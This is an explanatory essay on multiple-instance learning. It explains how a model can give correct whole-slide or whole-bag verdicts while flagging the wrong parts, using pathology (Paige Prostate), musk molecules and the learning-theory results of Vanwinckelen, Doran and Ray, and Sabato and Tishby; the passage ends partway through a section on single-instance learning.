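# When a Correct Overall Verdict Hides Wrong Evidence Selection in AI Systems

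## Whole inputs, their parts and the labels they carry

In multiple-instance learning (MIL), a machine learning model learns about the parts of an input from labels on whole inputs. The method is common because such labels are easy to obtain. Pathologists already record a diagnosis when they examine a tissue slide. According to *Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists*, the main attraction of MIL is that these diagnoses can serve as labels, so nobody has to outline every diseased area by hand. A model trained this way can learn to separate slides with tumor from slides without. Many such models also mark the region that determined their prediction. Medical records can confirm or refute the diagnosis, but there is usually nothing to check the marked region against. The practical problem is knowing when a correct diagnosis is good reason to trust the marked region too.

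According to *Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Diagnosis*, the scanned image of a tissue slide can exceed 100,000 pixels on each side. A standard image-recognition network can't process an image that large at once, so software cuts it into small patches. *GCE-MIL* (Li and Su, 2026) reports hundreds to tens of thousands of patches per slide. The slide as a whole has one label, "tumor" or "no tumor", and *PEAR-MIL* (2026) points out that the tissue that justifies the label may fill only a small fraction of the slide.

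Researchers call the slide a *bag* and each patch an *instance*. The *verdict* is the system's output for the whole bag, here "tumor" or "no tumor". A *flagged part* is an instance that the system presents as decisive for its verdict, such as a patch with a colored box around it.

### The standard assumption

Write f(x) = 1 if patch x contains tumor and f(x) = 0 if it does not, and write F(B) for the true label of the whole slide B. The standard assumption is that a single positive instance makes the whole bag positive, while a bag with no positive instances is negative:

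$$F(B) = \max_{x \in B} f(x)$$

The maximum is 1 if at least one patch has the value 1, even if thousands of others have the value 0. The values of f and F are facts about the tissue. A model estimates these values, and its verdict is its estimate of F(B).

The label "no tumor" gives much more information about a slide's patches than the label "tumor". If a slide is correctly labeled "no tumor", every patch on it is free of tumor, so one diagnosis determines the labels of all 10,000 patches. The label "tumor" establishes only that at least one patch contains tumor. There are 2ⁿ possible ways to label the n patches on a slide; "no tumor" rules out all but one, and "tumor" rules out only that one. Maron and Lozano-Pérez (1997) include this asymmetry in their statement of the problem. Ray, Scott and Blockeel (2007), in *Multi-Instance Learning*, add that the definition allows a positive bag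 to contain any number of positive instances, from one to all of them.

The choice of positive label also matters, as Foulds and Frank warn in *A Review of Multi-Instance Learning Assumptions*. If "no tumor" were the positive label, the formula would classify a slide as healthy if even one patch was healthy.

The assumption fits tumor detection very well, since one patch of cancer is enough to make a slide cancerous. For other tasks it can be false. Foulds and Frank collect the alternatives researchers have used, including rules that require several kinds of instance together and a "collective" rule under which every instance contributes equally to the bag's label. They complain that it is often unclear which rule a paper relies on.

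### The molecules that started it

*Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles* (Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez, 1997) introduces the problem with the example of a locksmith. Everyone on an office staff has a key to the supply room, but they hand over their whole key chains and won't say which key it is. The locksmith can't try the door, so he has to infer from the chains what shape a key must have to open it.

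Their real concern was drug molecules, which work by fitting into a pocket on a much larger molecule and change shape all the time as their bonds rotate. An experiment can show that a molecule binds without showing which shape bound. The molecule is the bag, and its possible shapes are the instances.

The test case was musk, a class of scents. One data set had 92 molecules with 476 shapes in total, the other had 102 molecules with 6,598 shapes, and human judges had classed each molecule as musk or not. Dietterich and colleagues described each shape by 166 measurements, most of them distances from a central point to the surface of the molecule. They searched for a rule in the form of a box, defined by upper and lower bounds on some of the measurements. A shape inside the box counts as active, and a molecule with at least one active shape counts as a musk. Their best algorithm classified 92.4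 percent of the molecules correctly in the smaller set and 89.2 percent in the larger one. A standard decision-tree program, which treated every shape of a musk molecule as active, classified 68.5 and 58.8 percent correctly.

They wanted the box, though, because it gave a rule for shapes that a chemist could use in design. It showed that one non-musk molecule fell short of two bounds, and adding a small group of atoms at that spot would make it a musk. Yet the percentages count molecules rather than shapes. Vanwinckelen (2017), in *Towards Declarative Statistical Inference*, notes that they don't explain this choice and suggests two reasons for it. Predicting whether a molecule is a musk is useful in itself, and nobody knew which shapes of the musk molecules were active, so there was not much else to count.

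Dietterich and colleagues partly got around this by building an artificial data set from a box they chose, so they knew the right answer in advance. On the smaller musk set, which has 92 molecules, their best algorithm scored 92.4 percent and a rival scored 91.3 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the artificial data the rival did much worse because it was bad at picking the measurements that mattered, a weakness that its score on the smaller musk set had not revealed. On the larger musk set its score then dropped to 80.4 percent.

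Foulds and Frank list several methods that do not strictly follow the standard assumption but still predict the musk molecules very competitively. High accuracy on molecules is therefore weak evidence for the assumption, and even weaker evidence for any particular shape.

### Three questions about a flagged part

Paige Prostate, a commercial program that the US medical regulator, the FDA, authorized in 2021, produces this kind of output. It labels each prostate biopsy slide "suspicious for cancer" or "not suspicious", and on a suspicious slide it marks the one point where cancer is most likely. Innolitics' *Paige Prostate* reproduces the FDA's summary of the evidence.

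Someone deciding whether to trust such a mark could be asking three different questions. The first is whether its label is correct, which here means that the patch the system treats as tumor does contain tumor. The second is whether the patch supports the verdict. A part supports a verdict if it shows the verdict to be true, so that a competent person who saw only this patch would have sufficient grounds for the diagnosis. The third is whether the model used the patch. Researchers call a mark faithful if the model used the marked part to reach its output.

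Paige Prostate raised 25 false alarms on 417 benign slides in the agency's study, and the summary attributes them to blurred scans, pen marks and other artifacts. A model that reacts to ink will also call a cancerous slide with ink on it cancerous, and its verdict will be correct even though it relied on the wrong evidence. The table gives four imaginary cases, each with a correct verdict.

| Case | Label correct? | Supports the verdict? | Used by the model? |
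|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict "tumor". The model reacted to a pen mark and flags the inked patch, which holds only healthy tissue. | No | No | Yes |
| Verdict "tumor". The model reacted to the pen mark, but a separate display routine flags a patch of real tumor. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Verdict "no tumor". The model flags a healthy patch that lowered its tumor score. | Yes | No | Yes |
| Verdict "tumor". The model adds up signals from many patches. The flagged patch shows obvious tumor and tipped the total, but its own score fell below the cutoff, so the patch map labels it healthy. | No | Yes | Yes |

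Under the standard assumption, one patch can prove that a slide contains tumor, but it takes all the patches to prove that it does not. This is why the healthy patch in the third case fails to support its verdict. Consistent with this, when Paige Prostate classes a slide as not suspicious, the viewer displays "Area of Interest Not Available". A patch that visibly contains tumor does support a positive verdict, so correctness and support nearly coincide there. They differ again when a verdict needs several parts together.

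Whether the model used a patch is the hardest of these to establish, because inspecting the patch isn't enough. One has to delete the patch and run the model again. Li and Su deleted the patches with the largest attention weights, the learned shares that patches receive in the combined result. Averaged over nine data sets and nine model designs, this changed macro-F1, a measure of classification quality from 0 to 1, by only 0.033. When they kept only those patches, it fell by 0.078.

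The deletion result does not quite establish that the models barely used the patches they ranked highest. Where tumor extends over many patches, a model can lose a few that it used and still reach the same verdict from the rest. On BRACS, a collection of breast-tissue slides, Li and Su also found that about 73 percent of the validation slides contained at least two separate small sets of patches, each sufficient by itself to preserve the model's verdict.

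### Counting correct labels

Accuracy is the share of cases that a model labels correctly. Counted over slides it is bag-level accuracy, and counted over patches it is instance-level accuracy. The true-positive rate, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of positive cases that the model labels positive. The true-negative rate, or specificity, is the share of negative cases that it labels negative. With p positive and n negative cases,

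$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR} + n \cdot \text{TNR}}{p + n}$$

The weights in this average can make it misleading for patches. If a slide has 10,000 patches and 50 of them contain tumor, a model that labels every patch healthy has an instance-level accuracy of 99.5 percent but a true-positive rate of zero.

Most models output a score, and someone then chooses the cutoff above which a case counts as positive. AUC, short for "area under the curve", does not require a cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. If two tumor patches score 0.9 and 0.4 and two healthy patches score 0.6 and 0.1, the tumor patch scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Scores unrelated to the truth give an AUC of 0.5. Because AUC compares pairs, it does not depend on how rare the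 positives are, so people like it for data of this kind.

Patch-level AUC is still a poor guide to whether a single flagged patch contains tumor. If the model reaches an AUC of 0.99 on the slide just described, the average tumor patch has about 100 of the 9,950 healthy patches ranked above it. The top-ranked patch, which is the one the pathologist sees, may well be healthy.

Vanwinckelen describes a better-fitting measure from image retrieval, called the *success rate*. For each bag that the model calls positive, it names the one instance most likely to be positive. The success rate is the share of positive bags in which the named instance is positive. The study of Paige Prostate in effect measured this. Three pathologists, who could not see the program's marks, outlined the cancer on image crops, and a mark counted as correct if it lay within a set distance of the agreed regions. Of 311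 slides with cancer, the program called 302 suspicious, a true-positive rate of 97.1 percent if only the verdict counts. The agency treated 8 of those 302 as misses because the mark was in the wrong place, which lowered the rate to 294 of 311, or 94.5 percent. The true-negative rate was 94.0 percent.

About one correct "suspicious" verdict in 38 came with a wrong location. That rate is low, and the sample was deliberately hard, with tumors of half a millimeter or less in nearly half of the cancer slides. But finding the 8 errors took three pathologists and hand-drawn outlines. Checking only the verdicts would have counted all 8 as successes.

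### Where such systems are in use

Pathology has gone furthest in using MIL. *Paige Prostate for prostate cancer*, a briefing from NICE, which advises the English health service on new treatments, describes the program as a deep-learning implementation of MIL. Its developers trained it on 33,543 slide images with labels taken from diagnostic reports. Imaging Technology News' *Leica Biosystems Adds Pathology Products to AI Store* (2026) reports that Leica Biosystems, a maker of slide scanners, added two Paige products to its online store in September 2026. Under the authorized procedure, the pathologist reads the slide first and then consults the program's mark. In the clinical study that Innolitics reproduces, the sensitivity of 16 pathologists rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points with the program's help. A pathologist can judge whether the marked tissue is cancer but cannot see whether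 the program relied on that tissue.

Other data come in the same form. A CT scan is a stack of image slices with a single report from a radiologist. An hour of security video may have the label "contains a fight" but no note of when the fight happens. Foulds and Frank mention text documents that researchers split into passages, where only the whole document has a topic label.

A language model that answers a question from a set of retrieved passages and cites one of them also fits the pattern. The passages are the bag, the answer is the verdict and the cited passage is the flagged part. Many questions have known answers, but far fewer come with a record of which passage justifies the answer. The standard assumption is also less certain to hold here than in the tumor case. One passage is enough to establish when a person was born, but it may take two to establish which of two people is older.

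## How wrong choices of parts can produce a correct verdict

The simplest model that follows the standard assumption labels each part separately and calls the bag positive if at least one part is labeled positive. On a slide with tumor, it can reach the verdict "tumor" by correctly labeling a tumor patch or by wrongly labeling a healthy patch as tumor. Slide-level accuracy counts both cases as correct. How often a mistake produces the right verdict depends on the model's error rates and on the number of parts in each bag. Vanwinckelen works out this relation in her thesis and, with colleagues, in *Instance-level accuracy versus bag-level accuracy in multi-instance learning* (2016).

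### The arithmetic for independent parts

Let TPR and TNR be the model's true-positive and true-negative rates, counted over parts, and suppose that its errors on different parts are independent, like coin tosses. A negative bag with n parts gets the correct verdict only if the model labels all n of them negative:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{negative bag}) = \text{TNR}^{\,n}$$

A positive bag with n negative and p positive parts gets the wrong verdict only if the model labels everything in it negative. For that to happen, the model has to be right about all n negative parts and wrong about all p positive ones, so

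$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{positive bag}) = 1 - \text{TNR}^{\,n}(1-\text{TPR})^{p}$$

A lower TNR makes this probability larger. On a positive bag, a mistake about a healthy part can only help the verdict.

Vanwinckelen illustrates the formulas with two invented models, called A and B here. Model A misses most positive parts, and model B labels nearly every part positive. The parts can be grouped into bags in two ways, both with one part in seven positive and half of the bags positive. With *long negative bags*, each negative bag has five parts and each positive bag has one positive and one negative part. With *long positive bags*, each negative bag has one part and each positive bag has one positive and five negative parts.

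| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| TNR | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Instance-level accuracy | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Bag-level accuracy, long negative bags | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Bag-level accuracy, long positive bags | 0.78 | 0.60 |

For A with long negative bags, the calculation is (0.7⁵ + 1 − 0.7 × 0.8) / 2 = (0.168 + 0.44) / 2 = 0.30. With long positive bags it is (0.7 + 1 − 0.7⁵ × 0.8) / 2 = (0.7 + 0.866) / 2 = 0.78. (The printed table in the thesis swaps the two models in one row and has 0.50 where the formula gives 0.49.)

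A is better than B at classifying parts in both cases, since the grouping does not affect its decisions about them. Yet someone who chose by bag-level accuracy would pick B in one case and A in the other. A's bag-level accuracy goes from 0.30 to 0.78 although the model has not changed. For this reason, Vanwinckelen regards TPR and TNR as more fundamental than either accuracy. She also simulated 500 random problems, in which the two accuracies tended to rise together but neither determined the other.

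Even A's good result is worth less than it looks. With long positive bags, A calls 87 percent of the positive bags positive. It flags the truly positive part in only 20 percent of them, because its TPR is 0.2 and each bag has one such part. So among the positive bags it gets right, the share in which it flagged the right part is 0.2 / 0.866, or 23 percent. In the other 77 percent, every flagged part is a false alarm. In general,

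$$P(\text{a positive part flagged} \mid \text{positive bag called positive}) = \frac{1-(1-\text{TPR})^{p}}{1-\text{TNR}^{\,n}(1-\text{TPR})^{p}}$$

A user who looked at the individual flags would do even worse. In positive bags, A flags an average of 1.5 negative parts and 0.2 positive ones, so about one flag in eight or nine is right. B flags the positive part in 90 percent of these bags, but it also flags four of the five negative parts, so its flags are nearly useless for finding the positive one.

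Wrong choices of parts are most likely to produce a correct verdict when the evidence is a small share of the bag, as with a tiny tumor on a large slide. If each bag had ten positive parts instead of one, A would flag at least one of them 89 percent of the time.

### What a low false-alarm rate can rule out

A false alarm cannot make the verdict on a positive bag wrong, but a single one makes the verdict on a negative bag wrong. The survey *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016) gives an extreme case in which a model mislabels 1 percent of the parts in every negative bag. It labels about 99 percent of the negative parts correctly but gets essentially every negative bag wrong. If the errors fall at random instead, some negative bags contain no errors and are classified correctly, about 4 in 100,000 when each bag has 1,000 parts.

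The same arithmetic can be used to estimate accuracy on parts from accuracy on verdicts. Suppose a model gives the correct verdict on 94 percent of healthy slides with 10,000 patches each. If its errors are independent, it can misjudge at most about six healthy patches in a million. A good record on large negative bags is therefore strong evidence that the model judges single parts correctly, at least healthy ones.

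It also limits the share of positive bags that a model can get right for the wrong reason. Let s be the share of negative bags with n parts that the model gets right. If the negative parts of positive bags resemble the parts of negative bags, the model raises a false alarm on a share 1 − s of the positive bags with n negative parts. The share of correct verdicts that rest on false alarms alone can't be higher than that. The number of negative parts must be the same in both kinds of bag. In the setting with long positive bags, each positive bag has five negative parts, and the limit for A is 83 percent. Calculating the limit from one-part negative bags, of which A gets 70 percent right, would wrongly give 30 percent.

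The figures for Paige Prostate fit this reasoning. The system wrongly flagged 6 percent of benign slides as suspicious. If it flags a slide whenever some spot scores above a cutoff, and if healthy tissue looks much the same on benign and cancer slides, its mark should land on healthy tissue on at most about 6 percent of cancer slides. The actual figure was 2.6 percent. A developer with only slide labels could therefore have estimated a ceiling for the wrong marks before anyone outlined a tumor.

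This reasoning assumes that healthy parts are alike in positive and negative bags, but *Multiple Instance Learning* warns that they can differ. Suppose a laboratory puts ink on every slide in which it finds cancer and on no others. A model that flags ink then never raises a false alarm on a benign slide. Its slide-level accuracy is perfect and the estimated ceiling is zero, yet every part it flags is wrong. Negative bags penalize random false alarms because these occur in both kinds of bag, but they can't penalize a model for flagging a decoy that occurs only in positive bags. Paige Prostate's tendency to flag pen marks was discovered because some of the benign slides had ink on them.

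Once a model has found one positive part, it is also not penalized for missing others. Results on CAMELYON16, a public set of lymph-node slides on which pathologists outlined the tumors, show this. *Task-oriented Embedding Counts* (2024) reports that most MIL methods reached a high patch-level AUC but a low F1, a score that falls if a model misses many positive patches or flags many healthy ones. It attributes the low F1 to the methods concentrating on a few patches, since one positive patch is enough to label the slide positive. In *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026), a slide classifier called TransMIL has a patch-level true-negative rate of 0.999 but a Dice score of 0.103. The Dice score measures the overlap between the flagged and outlined areas from 0 to 1.

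How much this matters depends on the use. A pathologist who wants one convincing patch loses little if the model misses the rest of the tumor, but someone measuring the tumor's extent can't use a map that leaves out much of it.

### From bags back to single parts

There is one case in which correct verdicts do settle everything. The standard assumption covers bags of any size, including a bag with one part, where the maximum runs over a single value:

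$$f(x) = F(\{x\})$$

A model that gave the correct verdict on every possible bag would also label every part correctly, because each part could be given to it as a separate bag. Vanwinckelen remarks that researchers have given this point little thought, although it follows directly from the definition. *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) applies it in a method called Single, which feeds each part to the model as its own bag and uses the output as that part's score. The method assumes that the parts are independent.

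The identity provides little assurance in practice, because test sets don't contain every possible bag and usually contain no one-part bags. If a model were right about every bag with two or more parts but answered "tumor" for any bag containing a single patch, it would score perfectly on ordinary slides, yet the method Single would label every healthy patch as tumor. A model that has only been given bags of thousands of patches may well behave oddly on a bag of one.

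A guarantee does exist in the other direction, from parts to bags. Doran and Ray (2016), in *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions*, prove it as their Lemma 1. If a model mislabels a share ε of the parts, and no bag has more than m parts, then

$$\text{bag-level error} \le m \cdot \varepsilon$$

Here ε is the chance that a part is labeled wrongly when we draw a bag at random and then a part at random from that bag. A verdict can be wrong only if at least one label in the bag is wrong, so there can't be more wrong verdicts than wrong labels. An average bag contains at most mε wrong labels, so the chance of a wrong verdict is at most mε. Doran and Ray assume that the parts of a bag are independent draws, but the proof doesn't need that assumption.

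With bags of up to 50 parts and one wrong label in a thousand, at most 5 percent of the verdicts are wrong. For slides with 10,000 patches, keeping the same 5 percent limit would require no more than one wrong label in 200,000. The bound can't be tightened in general, because if every bag is negative, has 100 parts and contains exactly one false alarm, 1 percent of the labels and all of the verdicts are wrong.

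The reverse does not hold with any multiplier. Take 100 bags of ten parts each. In 50 of them every part is positive, and in the other 50 every part is negative. A model that flags one part in each positive bag and nothing else makes no bag errors, but it mislabels 450 of the 1,000 parts, and no multiple of a zero bag error rate equals that 45 percent part error rate. The problem could be worse if all the bags were positive. Doran and Ray note that always answering "positive" would then label every bag correctly, although the bag labels would contain no information about the parts.

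Doran and Ray present the lemma as a clear connection between the two kinds of accuracy, while an early conference version of Vanwinckelen's analysis stressed how hard the two are to relate. These views do not really conflict, because the lemma applies when somebody already has an accurate part classifier and uses it on bags. Many training methods instead search for the part classifier that makes the fewest errors on bags, and Doran and Ray say it is not clear that a classifier found this way will label parts successfully. Li and Su make a similar complaint about slide models, whose attention weights are trained for classification and not for finding the patches that support a diagnosis.

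### Experiments on data with labeled parts

All of this leaves open how far the two kinds of accuracy come apart in practice. To find out, Vanwinckelen needed data in which the parts have known labels, and such data were rare. She used three families:

- photographs cut into 31 or 32 segments, where the task was to recognize one particular object;
- bags of newsgroup posts, in which on average only 3.6 percent of the posts in a positive bag were on the target topic;
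- bags of two to ten records that she assembled from ordinary data sets, such as census records and spam.

She trained 14 MIL methods on each data set, using only bag labels and mostly default settings, and measured accuracy and AUC for both bags and parts. She always tested on bags that were not used for training.

She then compared every pair of methods to see how often the one that was better on bags was also better on parts. Random guessing would give 50 percent. She reports a 95 percent confidence interval for each data set, and the table averages the midpoints of these intervals.

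| Data | Data sets | Better on parts too, by accuracy | Better on parts too, by AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 24 | 69% | 47% |
| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 68% | 80% |
| Assembled records | 27 | 74% | 79% |

The model with the higher bag-level accuracy is the worse classifier of parts roughly three times in ten. On the photographs, choosing by bag-level AUC is no better than chance. On six of the 24 photograph sets, the whole interval lies below 50 percent, so the method with the better bag-level AUC was usually worse on parts.

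The rank correlations vary just as much. A correlation of 1 means that the 14 methods rank in the same order on bags as on parts, and −1 means that the orders are opposite. For accuracy, the nine examples that Vanwinckelen prints range from 0.24 to 0.84. For AUC, they range from 0.45 to 0.96 on the posts and records, but from −0.56 to −0.41 on the photographs.

Bag size seems to have the effect that the formulas predict. In the bags of census records with one positive record each, the classifier that was more accurate on bags was also the better one on parts in about 81 percent of pairs of classifiers when bags had two records, and in about 67 percent when they had ten. The intervals overlap slightly, and in the spam data the decline is clear only for AUC.

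On one newsgroup dataset, two methods, MILR and MISMO, both classified 63.0 percent of the bags correctly, but MILR labeled 98.8 percent of the posts correctly and MISMO 8.8 percent. Nearly all the posts were negative, so a model that called every post negative would have scored about 98 percent. MISMO compares whole bags, and it labels a single post by treating it as a bag of one, using the identity f(x) = F({x}), although here it was trained on bags of about 40. It called more than nine-tenths of the negative posts positive. Yet its AUC on posts was 0.66, almost the same as MILR's 0.67, so most of the gap in accuracy probably comes from a cutoff that suited large bags and was badly wrong for single posts.

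A cutoff can't explain the results on photographs, because AUC doesn't involve one. For one target object, Diverse Density had the best bag-level AUC of the 14 methods, at 0.966, but only 0.568 on segments. Citation-kNN, which compares a bag with its nearest neighbors, had the best AUC on segments, at 0.833, but its bag-level AUC was 0.314, which is worse than chance.

Vanwinckelen looked at the individual predictions and found that methods built on the standard assumption almost always labeled the negative segments correctly but often missed positive ones. She concludes that such methods are often good at finding the most positive part of a bag but bad at finding all the positive parts. Her results are therefore less worrying for a system that shows its user a single flagged part. A method can miss most of an object's segments, and do poorly on every measure she used, while its top-ranked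 segment is right each time. The success rate, which checks only the top-ranked part, would show whether this happens, but her comparison uses accuracy and AUC over all parts.

The tables in Doran and Ray allow a similar check with five other methods, since they list both kinds of AUC for 45 sets of photographs, newsgroup posts and birdsong recordings. The method with the best bag-level AUC also has the best instance-level AUC on 13 of the 45 sets. Picking one of the five methods at random would be right on nine, on average. Many of the differences are small, but some are not. On one set of photographs, MI-SVM ranked the bags perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000, but reached only 0.795 on the segments. Ordinary supervised learning, which gives each segment the label of its bag, scored 0.981 on the bags and 0.965 on the segments. Choosing MI-SVM for its higher bag-level AUC would therefore gain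 0.019 on the bags but lose 0.170 on the segments.

A model can also do well both at classifying bags and at flagging the right parts. *milearn* (2025) describes a test with bags of handwritten digits, in which a bag was positive if it contained a chosen digit, such as a 3. The model classified 96 percent of the bags correctly and identified the key digit with 99 percent accuracy. The conditions were about as favorable as possible, because there was one clear-cut type of evidence and presumably no other digit that appeared only alongside it.

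*From Patches to Patients* (Boutaj, Fillioux and colleagues, 2026) reports a much closer agreement between patches and slides in pathology than Vanwinckelen found between parts and bags. Boutaj and colleagues compared 19 encoders, the networks that turn each patch into a list of numbers for the slide model. The encoders' ranking on patch tasks correlated at 0.925 with their ranking on slide tasks when the slide model averaged its patches, and at 0.814 when it used learned attention weights. But they trained their patch classifiers on patch labels, which a model trained on slide diagnoses never gets. Their result is good evidence that an encoder that describes patches well will also help with slides, but it doesn't show which patches the slide model would flag.

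## When labels on whole inputs determine the labels of their parts

If an irrelevant part always accompanies the part that makes a bag positive, a learner can't tell from bag labels which of the two is responsible. Doran and Ray give the example of photographs labeled "spoon" or "no spoon". Suppose every photograph of a spoon also shows a fork, and forks never appear without spoons. A model that detects forks would then label every photograph correctly, and so would one that detects spoons. More photographs of the same kind would not help, because both models would label them all the same way.

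A model that accepts either object would also be right every time. Considering this possibility makes it easier to see which photographs would show which rule the model follows.

| Photographs in the data | Rule "spoon" | Rule "fork" | Rule "spoon or fork" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only photographs with both objects (positive) or neither (negative) | Always right | Always right | Always right |
| The same, plus a spoon without a fork (positive) | Always right | Sometimes wrong | Always right |
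| The same, plus a fork without a spoon (negative) | Always right | Sometimes wrong | Sometimes wrong |

A photograph of a spoon without a fork shows that the label doesn't depend on forks alone, but a model could still flag a fork as its evidence and never give a wrong verdict. Only a photograph that contains a fork and has the label "no spoon" shows that forks don't count as evidence.

### How often negative parts must appear in negative bags

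Doran and Ray turn this observation into a condition on the data. Their model treats a bag as a probability distribution over parts instead of a finite list. The shapes listed for a molecule, for example, are only a sample, in which low-energy shapes are more likely to appear. Write P(x | B) for the probability of drawing part x from bag B. The model then produces labeled parts in three steps:

1. Draw a bag B at random, together with its label F(B).
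2. Draw one part x from B.
3. Give x the label of its bag.

After many repetitions, each kind of part has carried a positive label some share of the time. That share is

$$c(x) = P[F(B) = 1 \mid x]$$

A positive part never occurs in a negative bag, so c(x) = 1 for every positive part. The condition is that some number γ above 0 exists such that every negative part has

$$c(x) \le 1 - \gamma$$

In other words, each negative part must make at least a share γ of its appearances in negative bags. Suppose every photograph shows ten objects, and a single fork appears in each of 400 photographs with spoons and 100 without. Then c(fork) = 0.8, and γ can't be higher than 0.2, however often plates and napkins appear without spoons. The negative part with the highest c(x) determines γ for the whole data set. In the original example, forks have c(x) = 1, so γ is 0.

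Bag labels are enough to estimate c(x) for any kind of part that appears often, but they can't show that the condition holds. The parts that occur only in positive bags include all the positive parts and any decoys. To find out whether any of them are decoys, somebody has to look at the parts or know how the data was produced.

Doran and Ray (2014), in *Learning Instance Concepts from Multiple-Instance Data with Bags as Distributions*, call the condition mild. It is mild for background that can appear in any input, such as a table or a patch of healthy tissue, but it is a much stronger assumption for anything that tends to appear with the target. If a laboratory puts ink only on cancer slides, ink has c(x) = 1, and the guarantees below do not apply.

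### Bag labels as noisy part labels

When each part takes the label of its bag, negative labels are always correct but positive ones may be wrong. Learning theorists call this one-sided label noise. *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples* (Blum and Kalai, 1998) reduces learning from bags to learning with this kind of noise, which existing algorithms could already tolerate.

Their argument covers bags whose parts are drawn independently from one distribution shared by all bags, so every negative part has the same chance of receiving a wrong label. Sharing one distribution is a severe restriction, because it would mean that all molecules share the same shapes. Doran and Ray let each bag have its own distribution, so the chance of a wrong label can differ from one kind of part to another, as long as it never exceeds 1 − γ. They could do this because H. U. Simon showed in 2012 that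 learning remains possible under such uneven noise.

Simon's strategy considers only rules that reject every part seen in a negative bag, and picks the one that accepts the most parts from positive bags. In the spoon data, a single photograph of a fork without a spoon would eliminate every rule that accepts that fork.

Doran and Ray's Theorem 1 gives a number of examples that is enough for this strategy to learn to label parts:

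$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon\gamma}\left(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon\gamma} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)\right)$$

Here ε is the share of parts that the learned rule may mislabel, and δ is the probability that training fails to get the error that low. VC(𝓕), the VC dimension, measures the flexibility of the set 𝓕 of candidate rules as the largest number of parts they can label in every possible way. The theorem assumes that the true rule is one of the candidates, and the O leaves out a constant factor. Each example is one part from a newly drawn bag, so the formula in effect counts bags, and a slide with 10,000 patches contributes only one example.

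Halving γ slightly more than doubles the number. In the fork example, this is because a learner has to see forks in negative photographs. If only a share γ of forks are in such photographs, the chance that none of k sightings is in one is (1 − γ)ᵏ. For small γ, it takes about 3/γ sightings to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fork in a negative photograph.

### How large γ is likely to be

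For independent parts, γ follows directly from the size of the bags. A negative part in a bag of r parts is in a negative bag only if the other r − 1 parts are all negative. With p as the share of negative parts,

$$\gamma = p^{\,r-1}$$

The table applies this to bags of 100 parts.

| Share of negative parts, p | Share of bags that are negative | γ | Sightings for a 95% chance of one in a negative bag |
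|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.006 | about 480 |
| 0.90 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 | about 100,000 |

When one part in ten is positive, only about one bag in 38,000 is negative, so almost nothing in the data shows what a negative part looks like. The condition γ > 0 still holds and Theorem 1 still applies, but the required number of examples is too large to be practical for most purposes.

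In real bags, γ is usually higher than this formula predicts because positive parts cluster. Suppose half of all slides are benign, each slide has 10,000 patches, and each tumor slide has 50 tumor patches. About half of all healthy patches are then on benign slides, so γ is about 0.5 if healthy tissue looks the same on both kinds of slide. If the same number of tumor patches were scattered independently across all the slides, γ would be about 10⁻¹¹. Dependence between parts therefore helps when it concentrates positive parts in fewer bags, but it hurts when it makes a particular negative part occur alongside positive ones.

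Even when γ is 0.5, the guarantee requires many slides if positive parts are rare. In this imaginary set of slides, a model that labels every patch healthy has an error rate of only 0.25 percent, so ε has to be far below 0.0025 for the result to be informative about tumor patches. With ε = 0.0005, a VC dimension of 10 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 340,000 slides, before accounting for the unknown constant. The developers of Paige Prostate used about a tenth as many. The formula gives a worst-case figure for a method that uses one patch per slide, and real programs use far more of each slide, so it does not predict how many slides they need. Still, a theorem can guarantee that labels on parts are learnable and offer little reassurance about a particular product.

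### Learning verdicts without learning the evidence

No such condition is necessary for learning verdicts. Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, allow any distribution over bags, with any dependence between the parts. If the candidate rules for parts have VC dimension d and no bag has more than r parts, the resulting rules for bags have a VC dimension of at most

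$$\max\{16,\; 2d \log_2(2er)\}$$

where e is about 2.718. With d = 10, this is about 182 for bags of 100 parts and about 315 for bags of 10,000. The number of labeled bags that a learner needs is roughly proportional to this dimension, so bags a hundred times larger require less than twice as many examples.

The proof counts the ways the candidate rules can label the data. A rule's labels for the parts of a bag determine its label for the bag, so two rules can label a bag differently only if they label some part of it differently. The candidates therefore can't produce more patterns of labels on m bags than on the mr parts in those bags. A standard result limits the number of patterns on the parts to a power of mr, and the logarithm follows from this limit. The argument works for any known way of computing a bag's label from the labels of its parts, including the standard assumption.

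Sabato and Tishby state explicitly that their result applies only to bags, and they too give the example of data in which every bag is positive.

Sabato and Tishby's guarantee applies in full to the spoon data, and a learner that returns the rule "fork" satisfies it, since all its verdicts are right. Doran and Ray's guarantee does not apply, because γ = 0. A learner can learn accurate verdicts from these photographs but not the correct evidence. The guarantee for verdicts also holds only while new photographs come from the same source as the old ones. If someone photographs a fork by itself, the rule "fork" will give a wrong verdict.

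Learning to label parts, unlike learning to label whole bags, does not require every positive bag to contain a positive part. Doran and Ray describe a photograph of a notebook that is positive although none of its segments is, because the segmentation software merged the notebook with the table. For correct verdicts on whole bags, their theorem requires a minimum share π of positive parts in every positive bag and a sample of at least (1/π) ln(2/ε) parts from each test bag, where ε is the permitted bag error. With π = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, that means 300 parts. Their result on labeling parts has neither requirement. A positive bag without positive parts only makes its negative parts slightly harder to distinguish from positive ones, which lowers γ.

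### Good rankings and bad labels

Single-instance learning gives each part its bag's label and trains an ordinary learning algorithm on the parts. This sounds crude because it trains the model to classify all the healthy tissue on a cancer slide as cancer. Studies rarely included the method after it performed poorly on the musk molecules.

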